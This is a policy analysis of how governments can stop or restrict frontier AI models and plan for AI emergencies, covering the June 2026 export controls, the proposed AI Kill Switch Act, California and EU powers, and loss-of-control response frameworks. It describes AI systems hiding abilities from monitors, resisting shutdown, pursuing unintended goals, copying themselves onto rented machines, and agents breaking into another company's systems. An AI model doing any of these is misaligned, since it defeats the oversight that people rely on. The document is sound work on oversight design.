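Opponents of mandatory testing worry about delay, since Chinese developers are less than a year behind. A month's wait before every release would delay sales more than research, because engineers can work on the next model in the meantime. Agencies could also shorten the wait by running their tests while the developer runs its own. Delay would do much more harm if a review had no deadline, or if an understaffed agency had five models waiting at once.

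Secrecy is a harder problem. Like a file of incident reports, a collection of details about every frontier model would attract spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service notes. Testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's machines and not copying the weights, but their reports on what each model can do and how its safeguards fail would still be worth stealing.

AI companies disagree about what role the government should have. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block high-risk models, while OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws. Google prefers an independent body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. Even if Congress chose mandatory tests, it would still have to decide what happens when a model fails one, because the authority to test a model does not include the authority to order it stopped.

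### The June 2026 export controls

The Trump administration used export controls to require a license for two AI models ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing under the order itself. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a license for exports that the general rules might otherwise allow. Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

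The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

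The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Commerce let roughly 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Mills. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The shutdown had lasted 19 days.

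The letter was consistent with the executive order, whose no-licensing clause covers only the section on frontier models and which leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented and questions whether the law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. Laws about transferring sensitive technology don't obviously apply to a customer who types questions into a model and never receives the weights. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government also didn't publish its order to Anthropic, so outsiders had to rely on the company's description.

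The episode shows that the government can get a model switched off very quickly. But export law fit the danger poorly. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter didn't restrict American users. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

Officials would have found that problem earlier if they had prepared a procedure. They could have asked each major developer which users, functions and regions it could cut off separately, and how long each would take. They could also have agreed on which organizations needed uninterrupted access and what a developer had to fix before the controls ended. In June it took two weeks to exempt the trusted users and another four days to lift the restrictions.

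### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would create a specific power to order AI systems stopped. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others through an interface or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

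Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end all users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the system down

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to throttle or suspend a system as well as to shut it down. If Anthropic had been able to disable Fable 5's hacking ability on June 12, most of its customers might not have noticed.

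The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
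- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Only the item on unintended harm requires an injury or financial loss, so the government could often act before a disaster. The definition of loss of control is so broad that it would cover an agent that changed one of its own safety restrictions without permission, even if an engineer changed the setting back a minute later. The bill partly offsets this breadth by requiring any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

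The list is also too narrow, because it doesn't clearly cover either of the year's two best-known emergencies. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public only days before, began in an internal test. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company's systems, but OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the evaluation was still running. The June case probably wouldn't have qualified, because officials were acting on a report that a bypass existed.

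A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

The bill sets no end date for an order. If the Secretary issues one at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company files at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it, but the court has no deadline to rule. A mistaken order could therefore last for months unless the court suspended it or the Secretary lifted it.

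The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the shutdown rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if an order stopped all its sales, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene, which such a company would probably fear more than the fine.

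The reporting deadline is another weak point. The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, so the Secretary might learn of it too late for an emergency order to help.

### Other designs for a stopping power

California considered a shutdown requirement before Congress did. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The 2025 draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analyzed would have required them only to disclose whether they had kept that ability.

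Newsom reopened the question in September 2026 with Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend an emergency shutoff mechanism by November 16 (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). The recommendations, made with advice from four outside experts, came out two days late. Under them, companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refuses to act itself (CalMatters, carried by Lost Coast Outpost as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

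California's plan is better than the House bill in three ways. Companies would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is much stronger evidence than a written assurance. They would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks still within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, a danger that can develop entirely inside a company.

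None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress could still override any resulting state law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also displace state AI laws.

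Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft too weak. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on overriding state laws, which is separate from the court requirement.

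The EU already has such powers under the AI Act. The Commission can require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. It can then request that the developer meet its legal duties or reduce a serious risk, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can face the same maximum fine as for breaching its other duties. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a formal dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments from it. This process looks better suited to a risk that emerges over several weeks than to a model that is attacking a power grid.

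| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Risk from foreign access | Used in June, then withdrawn |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | House bill |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked draft |
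| California's plan | State officials | An emergency in which the company won't act | Recommendations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | In force |

### What an order can't reach

All these powers work through a company that controls the model, so they do little about weights that have been published or stolen. National borders also limit them. A US order applies to a US company's servers, and an order from Brussels can keep a model off the European market while it runs elsewhere. Foreign developers are also becoming more important. In August, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described officials debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with American ones. Washington could ban American companies from using such a model, but it couldn't stop an attacker in a third country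 from running it.

Even inside the United States, the House bill leaves a gap when an unknown model runs on rented machines. The cloud company doesn't appear to be a covered company, because it only rents out the hardware and doesn't operate the model or offer it to anyone. The developer is covered if it is large enough, but it can't switch off a copy on somebody else's machines. The Secretary could therefore give orders to a large developer, but apparently not to the cloud company that controls the hardware. Extending the bill to cloud providers would be a simple and valuable change.

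Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. An agent that has broken into a network may have stolen passwords, installed ordinary software or started other programs. These can keep causing harm after the model stops, so somebody still has to clean the affected systems. The bill's requirement to preserve records would help, because investigators could use them to reconstruct where the agent had been.

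### The harm from a sudden shutdown

The more useful a model is, the more damage a sudden shutdown does. A law firm can wait a few days, but a hospital or utility that relies on the model to detect intrusions may be exposed to attack immediately. Executive Order 14409 will probably increase that dependence because it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations have few specialists who could take over if the model were shut down.

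A model that can find software weaknesses helps both attackers and defenders, so when the June controls turned it off for everyone, they also took a tool away from defenders. Commerce recognized this when it restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners first. An order that preserved those partners' access from the start would have done much less harm.

As a made-up example, suppose a shutdown costs users $200 million a day and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. A one-week shutdown costs $1.4 billion, so it is worth ordering if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1.4 percentage points. A 30-day shutdown costs $6 billion, so it has to lower the chance by more than 6 points.

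Officials can justify a short shutdown on weak evidence, but they should need stronger evidence to extend it. Backup systems and partial restrictions reduce the daily disruption, which makes it easier to act early. Developers and customers have to arrange these beforehand. A hospital that has never tried switching to an older model is unlikely to do it smoothly when a shutdown is ordered.

Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compares a required kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must have. The comparison works well for the duty to build a switch, which imposes little burden until somebody uses it, but less well for the government's power to use it, because shutting down a model could also disrupt others who depend on it.

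### Agency orders and court orders

The best argument for letting an agency decide is that it can act within hours on secret or incomplete information. CISA or the NSA may learn from an intercepted message that an attack has started, well before anyone could prepare a court case. Agencies also employ people who understand the technology, though not always enough of them.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it, sometimes without first hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Proof is therefore a larger difficulty with Anthropic's test than speed. On the first day of an emergency, officials may have only some strange network traffic and an engineer's concerns. A careful judge might well decide that this does not establish an imminent catastrophic risk, and better evidence could arrive too late.

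The case for judges rests on the risk of error and abuse. An official who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so over a political dispute. The June letter gives some reason for concern, since the government neither published it nor had to persuade anyone outside the executive branch. Five Democratic senators later questioned its basis, according to 高. Challenging the letter in court would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

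Under existing law, a state can take an AI company to court. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Such litigation can correct a company's long-term conduct, but it is poorly suited to an emergency in which the state must first work out which laws the company broke.

The House bill lets companies seek judicial review of a shutdown order, but the review comes late, and the official who issued the order reconsiders it first. A better design would let the agency order a shutdown that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it on stronger evidence. The agency could still act quickly, and the government, rather than the company, would have to justify a long shutdown. Congress could add this to the House bill in a sentence or two, and California's legislators could include it in theirs from the start.

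## Plans for who acts in an AI emergency

A legal power to stop a model is of little use in an emergency if nobody has decided who will use it. A response plan has to set out beforehand who can declare an emergency and on what evidence, who then leads, and what the leader may do at each level of severity. It also has to cover how developers and computing providers join the response, who informs the public, and when the emergency ends. China has started to add AI to its national emergency system, while the United States, Britain and Australia would mostly rely on plans written for other kinds of emergency.

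### Declaring an emergency

Wasil and colleagues divide the government's work into detecting a threat, escalating the information to officials with authority, and responding. Escalation could fail simply because a junior official who receives an alarming report about a model doesn't know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who doesn't see why it matters. The second failure is especially likely when the dangerous ability is skill at AI research, which sounds harmless to someone who has spent a career on terrorism or missiles.

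Their main remedy is an AI emergency preparedness office, modeled on the federal office for pandemic preparedness. It would forecast dangerous AI abilities, write plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president in an emergency. They also want at least one government hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency. Finally, they want plans to include "triggers", events that activate a plan without a fresh debate.

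*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk. The report recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

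A loose definition would lead to false emergencies, and officials who declare several of those will find it harder to declare a real one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook for Apollo Research, try to prevent this by separating degrees of loss of control. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic damage as a stand-in for both. This gave them three degrees:

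- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Emergency plans are mostly for bounded loss of control, since a company can handle a deviation itself and nobody is left to respond after a strict loss of control. The degrees should therefore help planners choose scenarios, but they would work less well as triggers for a response, because on the first day an official has some odd network traffic and no damage estimate. The warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose are easier to use early because they depend on how a system behaves, although the boundaries between levels need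 refining.

Much of the playbook concerns prevention. It advises organizations to examine where they use an AI system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what they have authorized it to do, and to limit each to what the task needs. Responders would benefit from the same information. If an agent at a power company misbehaves, they can use an up-to-date list of what it could reach to decide which systems to check first.

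### Matching authority to severity

The framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies after control has been lost, when regaining it is extremely costly but possible. It treats accidents differently from adversarial systems, which work against the people trying to regain control. In an accident, no system is trying to escape. For example, many trading agents might react to one another faster than people can supervise them.

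For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs that operators install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic emergency shutdowns. Against adversaries, the framework calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each step needs approval from a more senior authority than the last and stays in place until somebody verifies that the threat is gone. The measures fall into three classes.

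| Class | Reach of the measures | Who has to act or decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data center | Usually the developer or operator, without outside help |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on computing, networks or robots | National authorities, often together with other countries |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | The highest level of political authority |

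This link between severity and authority is the framework's most useful addition. A data center manager should be able to disconnect one building without a president's permission, but should not be able to disconnect a country. An incident may escalate abruptly from Class 0 to Class 1, however. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data center will rarely be confined to two or three. The official who approves Class 1 measures may get very little warning, so a plan should also name a deputy who can approve them at night.

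Class 2 measures are harder to justify. They would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so the framework reserves them for a threat to humanity's survival or control of its future, and requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may not come quickly, and suggests that operators might need a protocol for shutting down by default if they can't reach the people in charge. That seems dangerous, because a communications failure with an innocent cause could then trigger the most destructive measure in the plan.

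The framework also separates accidents from adversaries, but responders may not know which they face, as with the unknown model on rented machines. It has no separate path for a human thief. A practical plan would begin with measures that suit every explanation, such as isolating the machines and preserving the records, and would choose a path only once investigators know more.

Gruetzemacher also argues for backup power and more robust supplies of food and medicine, to reduce the harm that containment itself would do. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can withstand it. Unlike most preparation for loss of control, these measures would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped, because storms and wars interrupt the same supplies.

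### Companies and the public

A government can't contain a model without help from the companies that run it. Wasil and colleagues want plans to include simple flowcharts and the contact details of people at AI companies, computing providers and security agencies. Their example is the Transportation Department's emergency guidebook, which helps firefighters with chemical spills. They also suggest stationing government auditors inside the leading developers, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. An auditor who already knows the engineers could save officials hours of searching for someone who can answer a technical question.

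Besides exchanging contact details, officials and AI companies need to discuss in advance what the company should do in an emergency. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, lists measures for them to discuss, including restricting access to a model, changing its settings, rolling a service back to an earlier version, and working with computing providers. For each measure, the parties should know who can authorize it and which essential services it would interrupt.

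Informing the public is harder when AI can also produce false reports about the emergency. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a warning from the Alan Turing Institute's security research center that people already use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks and similar events. The center wants a dedicated British strategy for this. Such a strategy would treat AI as a complication of other crises, so it would cover only a small part of what a plan for a stolen or uncontrolled model needs.

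Britain's Government Communications describes a pool of more than 100 crisis communicators whom it can send to departments under pressure, with defined reporting lines to the prime minister's office. In an AI emergency, these communicators would also need a technical adviser, because the first useful message may be specific, such as which AI services hospitals should stop relying on. They would have to leave out details that could help someone repeat the attack.

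### Ending the emergency

Containing a system and removing the threat are separate tasks. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift restrictions before removing the threat, they will be roughly back where they started. After an accident, removal may be as simple as switching off the mechanism the agents used to coordinate, and systems can restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. If the system is adversarial, it is much harder to be sure that no copies remain. Permanent restrictions would be the surest method, but few societies would accept them.

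Someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to restart a model that was shut down, and the obvious candidates are all biased. The developer loses money every day its model is off. The agency that ordered the shutdown will be blamed if it allows a restart and the problem returns, but it faces little criticism for waiting another week. Agreeing on the required tests before an emergency would reduce both biases. It would also help to have someone outside both organizations confirm the results.

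### China's emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on a list of areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Under the country's Emergency Response Law, officials manage an emergency in four phases:

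- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 applied the four phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They advise companies to prepare before an emergency, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly, and review their response afterwards. The categories come from an existing national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, so even China's AI guidelines partly extend its cyber arrangements.

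China is the only country discussed here that names AI in its main emergency plan. Open Forum calls it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but that may overstate the importance of an entry on a list and a set of guidelines for companies. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. A 2024 draft of its basic security standard mentioned models that copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The final version covers 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination and commercial fairness, and companies don't have to test for catastrophic abilities before release.

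The paper's main recommendation is to require those tests, along with safety frameworks in which developers commit beforehand to specific safeguards for each dangerous ability. This would strengthen the first two phases. The response phase would need other measures, and some of the paper's suggestions are very basic, such as setting up dedicated channels between developers and the authorities, and working with computing providers to look for models that are copying themselves. Developers' voluntary efforts have fallen short. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and none has done so.

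Chinese regulators can still act quickly. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they soon restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies over data security concerns. But restricting a product in state bodies is much easier than finding a model that is running somewhere without authorization.

### Existing plans in the United States and Britain

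In the United States, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan would probably apply first. It builds on a 2016 presidential directive that gave the FBI the lead in pursuing attackers and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. The directive defines a cyber incident by the danger to computer systems and the information on them, and doesn't mention AI. If people were dying or the power was out, officials would also turn to the National Response Framework, the general federal disaster plan. Its 2019 edition organizes federal help into 15 functions, such as transportation and public health, but none is for AI. Wasil and colleagues found that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how ready the country is for disasters, also leaves out AI.

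The administration's AI Action Plan would add AI to existing plans. CNAS calls it a high-level blueprint that leaves open how agencies would carry it out, under what authority, and which agency would lead. If no human attacker was involved, the White House would have to choose the lead agency during the emergency.

In Britain, the department that handles a subject day to day normally also plans for and leads the response to its emergencies, as Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains. If the right department is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response in the meantime, under UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. For a catastrophe that cascades across the whole country, the central crisis manual, UK Government's *The Amber Book*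 (2025), puts the Cabinet Office in charge of coordination and keeps a lead department for its expertise, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*.

Usefully, these arrangements could start without anyone first proving that AI was involved. But the lead department drafts any emergency regulations, according to the appendices to the UK Government's *Amber Book*, so delay or confusion in choosing it could also hold up the legal powers. In a UK parliamentary hearing, a questioner asked a minister whether the lead-department model needs changing, since most emergencies now spread quickly across several sectors. Witnesses had said the system focused heavily on response and recovery and gave little attention to planning.

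The government hasn't publicly named a plan for loss of control. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Narayan (2026) replied by describing the AI Security Institute's research and up to £27 million in research funding. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, said that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss of control, while the national register treats AI as a long-term challenge. The technology department is therefore the most likely lead, but a cloud company couldn't tell from this whom to call in an emergency.

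Legal authority over AI companies is another gap. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. The UK government could consider these powers in its current review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on crisis response.

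### A separate plan or an annex

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia's government promised to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework. Open Forum argues that officials would fall back on the cyber plan, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. That plan covers events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. Grundy and Sadler argue that a model could coach someone in making a biological weapon without affecting any of these. They expect that officials would be unsure who leads, and that the wrong people would respond with the wrong instructions.

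The case for using existing plans is that most emergencies need the same help whatever caused them. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a foreign army or an AI agent cut the power. For this reason, Britain prepares for the consequences that different risks share, as the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains. If officials could activate a separate AI plan only once they knew that AI was the cause, they might also spend the first day arguing about which plan to use.

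Who should act depends on the emergency. Theft of model weights is a breach of confidentiality, so a cyber incident plan fits it well, provided somebody on the response team understands what the thief can do with the model. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, health agencies and the police already know how to deal with an outbreak and a suspect. They would lack someone who can work out which model was used, get its developer to block similar requests, and preserve the records. An annex of a few pages to their existing plans could fill that gap.

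Cyber plans fit loss of control worst. The harm can come from both the model's behavior and a compromised system, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so Grundy and Sadler go slightly too far in attributing it only to the model's behavior. But suppose the unknown model on the rented machines arrived through a properly paid account. A cyber team could find no breach at the cloud company and close the case while the developer kept running other copies of the model.

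An annex to the cyber plan therefore seems enough for theft and misuse, as long as officials can activate it on suspicion. Loss of control needs more, because the decisions may reach far beyond a cyber agency's authority. It needs a named leader for cases with no attacker, a set of escalating measures like Gruetzemacher's, and agreed tests for a restart. Getting this written matters more than whether a government calls it a plan or an annex. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Grundy and Sadler's plan would work through Australia's existing National Coordination Mechanism, which brings officials and infrastructure operators together in a crisis. They mainly want it to include AI companies, data center operators and AI experts.

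### Notifying other countries

A model can run in one country while its developer is in another and its victims are in a third. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three events would trigger one immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone copies weights out of a developer's systems, or a developer loses control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

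When the criteria were tested on ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert to other countries, and three for no international action. The method worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. It also grouped smaller incidents with a common cause, which most reporting laws don't do. But one of the three incidents it judged to need no international action was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, and in a real emergency that may still be unclear when a warning would be most useful to other governments.

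Governments would also need an agreement on what happens after the call. Chatham House recommends drafting such agreements before a crisis and keeping them ready. It cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, that negotiators had fully drafted years before politicians were ready to adopt it.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure terms could require governments to warn other countries, but only if negotiators specify which incidents to report, how soon and to whom. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on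 AI, which could decide who in Britain would receive such warnings.

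## How a government can choose which capabilities to build

A response plan can rely only on actions the government is able to take. Cutting off a model's computing power, for example, requires legal authority, technical staff and contacts at cloud companies, all of which cost money and take time to arrange. A government can't build every capability at once, so it has to choose which to build.

Capability-based planning starts from what a government might need to do, whereas the usual approach is to rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst ones. Planners imagine many different emergencies, without estimating how likely each one is, and look for capabilities that would help in a large share of them. American defense planners and Dutch flood engineers already use related methods, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody has seriously applied capability-based planning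 to AI.

### What a risk ranking leaves out

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is a classified ranking of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely ones. The department then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact, and these scores determine its position on a grid. The 2026 public version contains 95 risks, according to the UK Government guide to it.

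A risk has to qualify before it is placed on the grid. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence an older description of the method, apparently from before 2022. Under that description, there had to be a credible possibility that the risk would occur within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead show that somebody had the intent and ability to carry one out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

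Mengesha and colleagues criticize both limits, but the time limit has since become less strict. The current guide uses a two-year horizon for malicious risks and a five-year horizon for all others. If officials expect a dangerous AI capability to appear in three years, the assessment would therefore cover an accident with the model but not its deliberate misuse. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that a two-year outlook leads to the wrong answer. The official who defended it said that a shorter period allows a more nuanced account of each risk. That is a reasonable argument for terrorism, where intelligence goes out of date quickly, but two years leaves little time to build anything.

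The likelihood floor excludes fewer risks than it seems to. If officials gave an AI disaster a 1 percent chance over five years, that would be about 1 in 500 a year, or 200 times the floor. The evidence requirement is a larger obstacle, because the older method also set aside risks that nobody had enough evidence to assess. The alternative test for attackers requires both intent and ability, so it would similarly miss a group that wants to make a biological weapon and can't today, but could with next year's models.

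The national register also lists AI among its long-term challenges, which the guide calls chronic risks and which go through a separate assessment. Departments must explain how chronic risks worsen sudden emergencies, so an entry on cyberattacks can take account of AI. But this is the wrong category for emergency planning, because a model that copies itself onto rented machines is a sudden emergency.

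Even if the NSRA included such a case, its likelihood score would mean little. If one expert gave it a 0.1 percent chance over five years and another gave it 10 percent, the first estimate would score 1 on the register's five-point scale and the second would score 4. Ranking works much better for floods, because officials have long records and can estimate how many homes are at risk.

### Scenarios and capabilities

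Mengesha and colleagues build their scenarios from four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration (someone uses AI to gain power that others can't check), biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features and look for one scenario for each combination, which gives eight per class.

| Class | Three features that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether access to the AI is concentrated or spread out; whether the harm is tangible; whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself |
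| Power concentration | Whether somebody intends the outcome; whether the actor is authorized to use the AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
| Biological | Intent; authorization; concentration |
| Cyber | Intent; concentration; action without human approval |

In one biological scenario, a terrorist group might use a widely available model, while another might involve an accident at the only authorized laboratory with access to a specialized one. Setting the features beforehand makes it harder for planners to list only the emergencies that already worry them. If several scenarios fit the same combination, planners include the most severe one. Four classes should produce 32 scenarios, though the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another.

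Each scenario also gets a severity rating of 1 for a national or systemic crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

The method describes a capability as an action paired with a target. For example, the pair "contain" and "deployment" means cutting off a model that is in use. The study lists 65 of these pairs. They describe what a government might need to do. Finding out whether a particular government can do it requires a separate audit.

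### Rating each capability

A rater then takes one capability and one scenario and makes five judgments.

| Judgment | Meaning | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The scenario creates a need for the capability | Yes or no |
| Deployable | A competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary | The response fails without it, and nothing can replace it | Yes or no |
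| Effectiveness | How much it changes the outcome | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Side effects | The harm that using it causes | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

Timing strongly affects these answers. A shutdown on the first day deserves no credit if nobody would have known to order it, even if it looks very effective. The raters therefore divide each scenario into steps and look for the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action can reach its target. They rate effectiveness and side effects from that point.

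The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, has an effectiveness of at least 2 and has side effects no worse than 2:

score = scenarios in which the capability passes ÷ all scenarios

Here is an invented example with two capabilities and eight scenarios. Each cell gives effectiveness, then side effects. A dash means the capability doesn't apply.

| Scenario | Bring agencies and companies together | Cut off the model |
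|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 6 | 2, 1 | – |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 8 | – | – |

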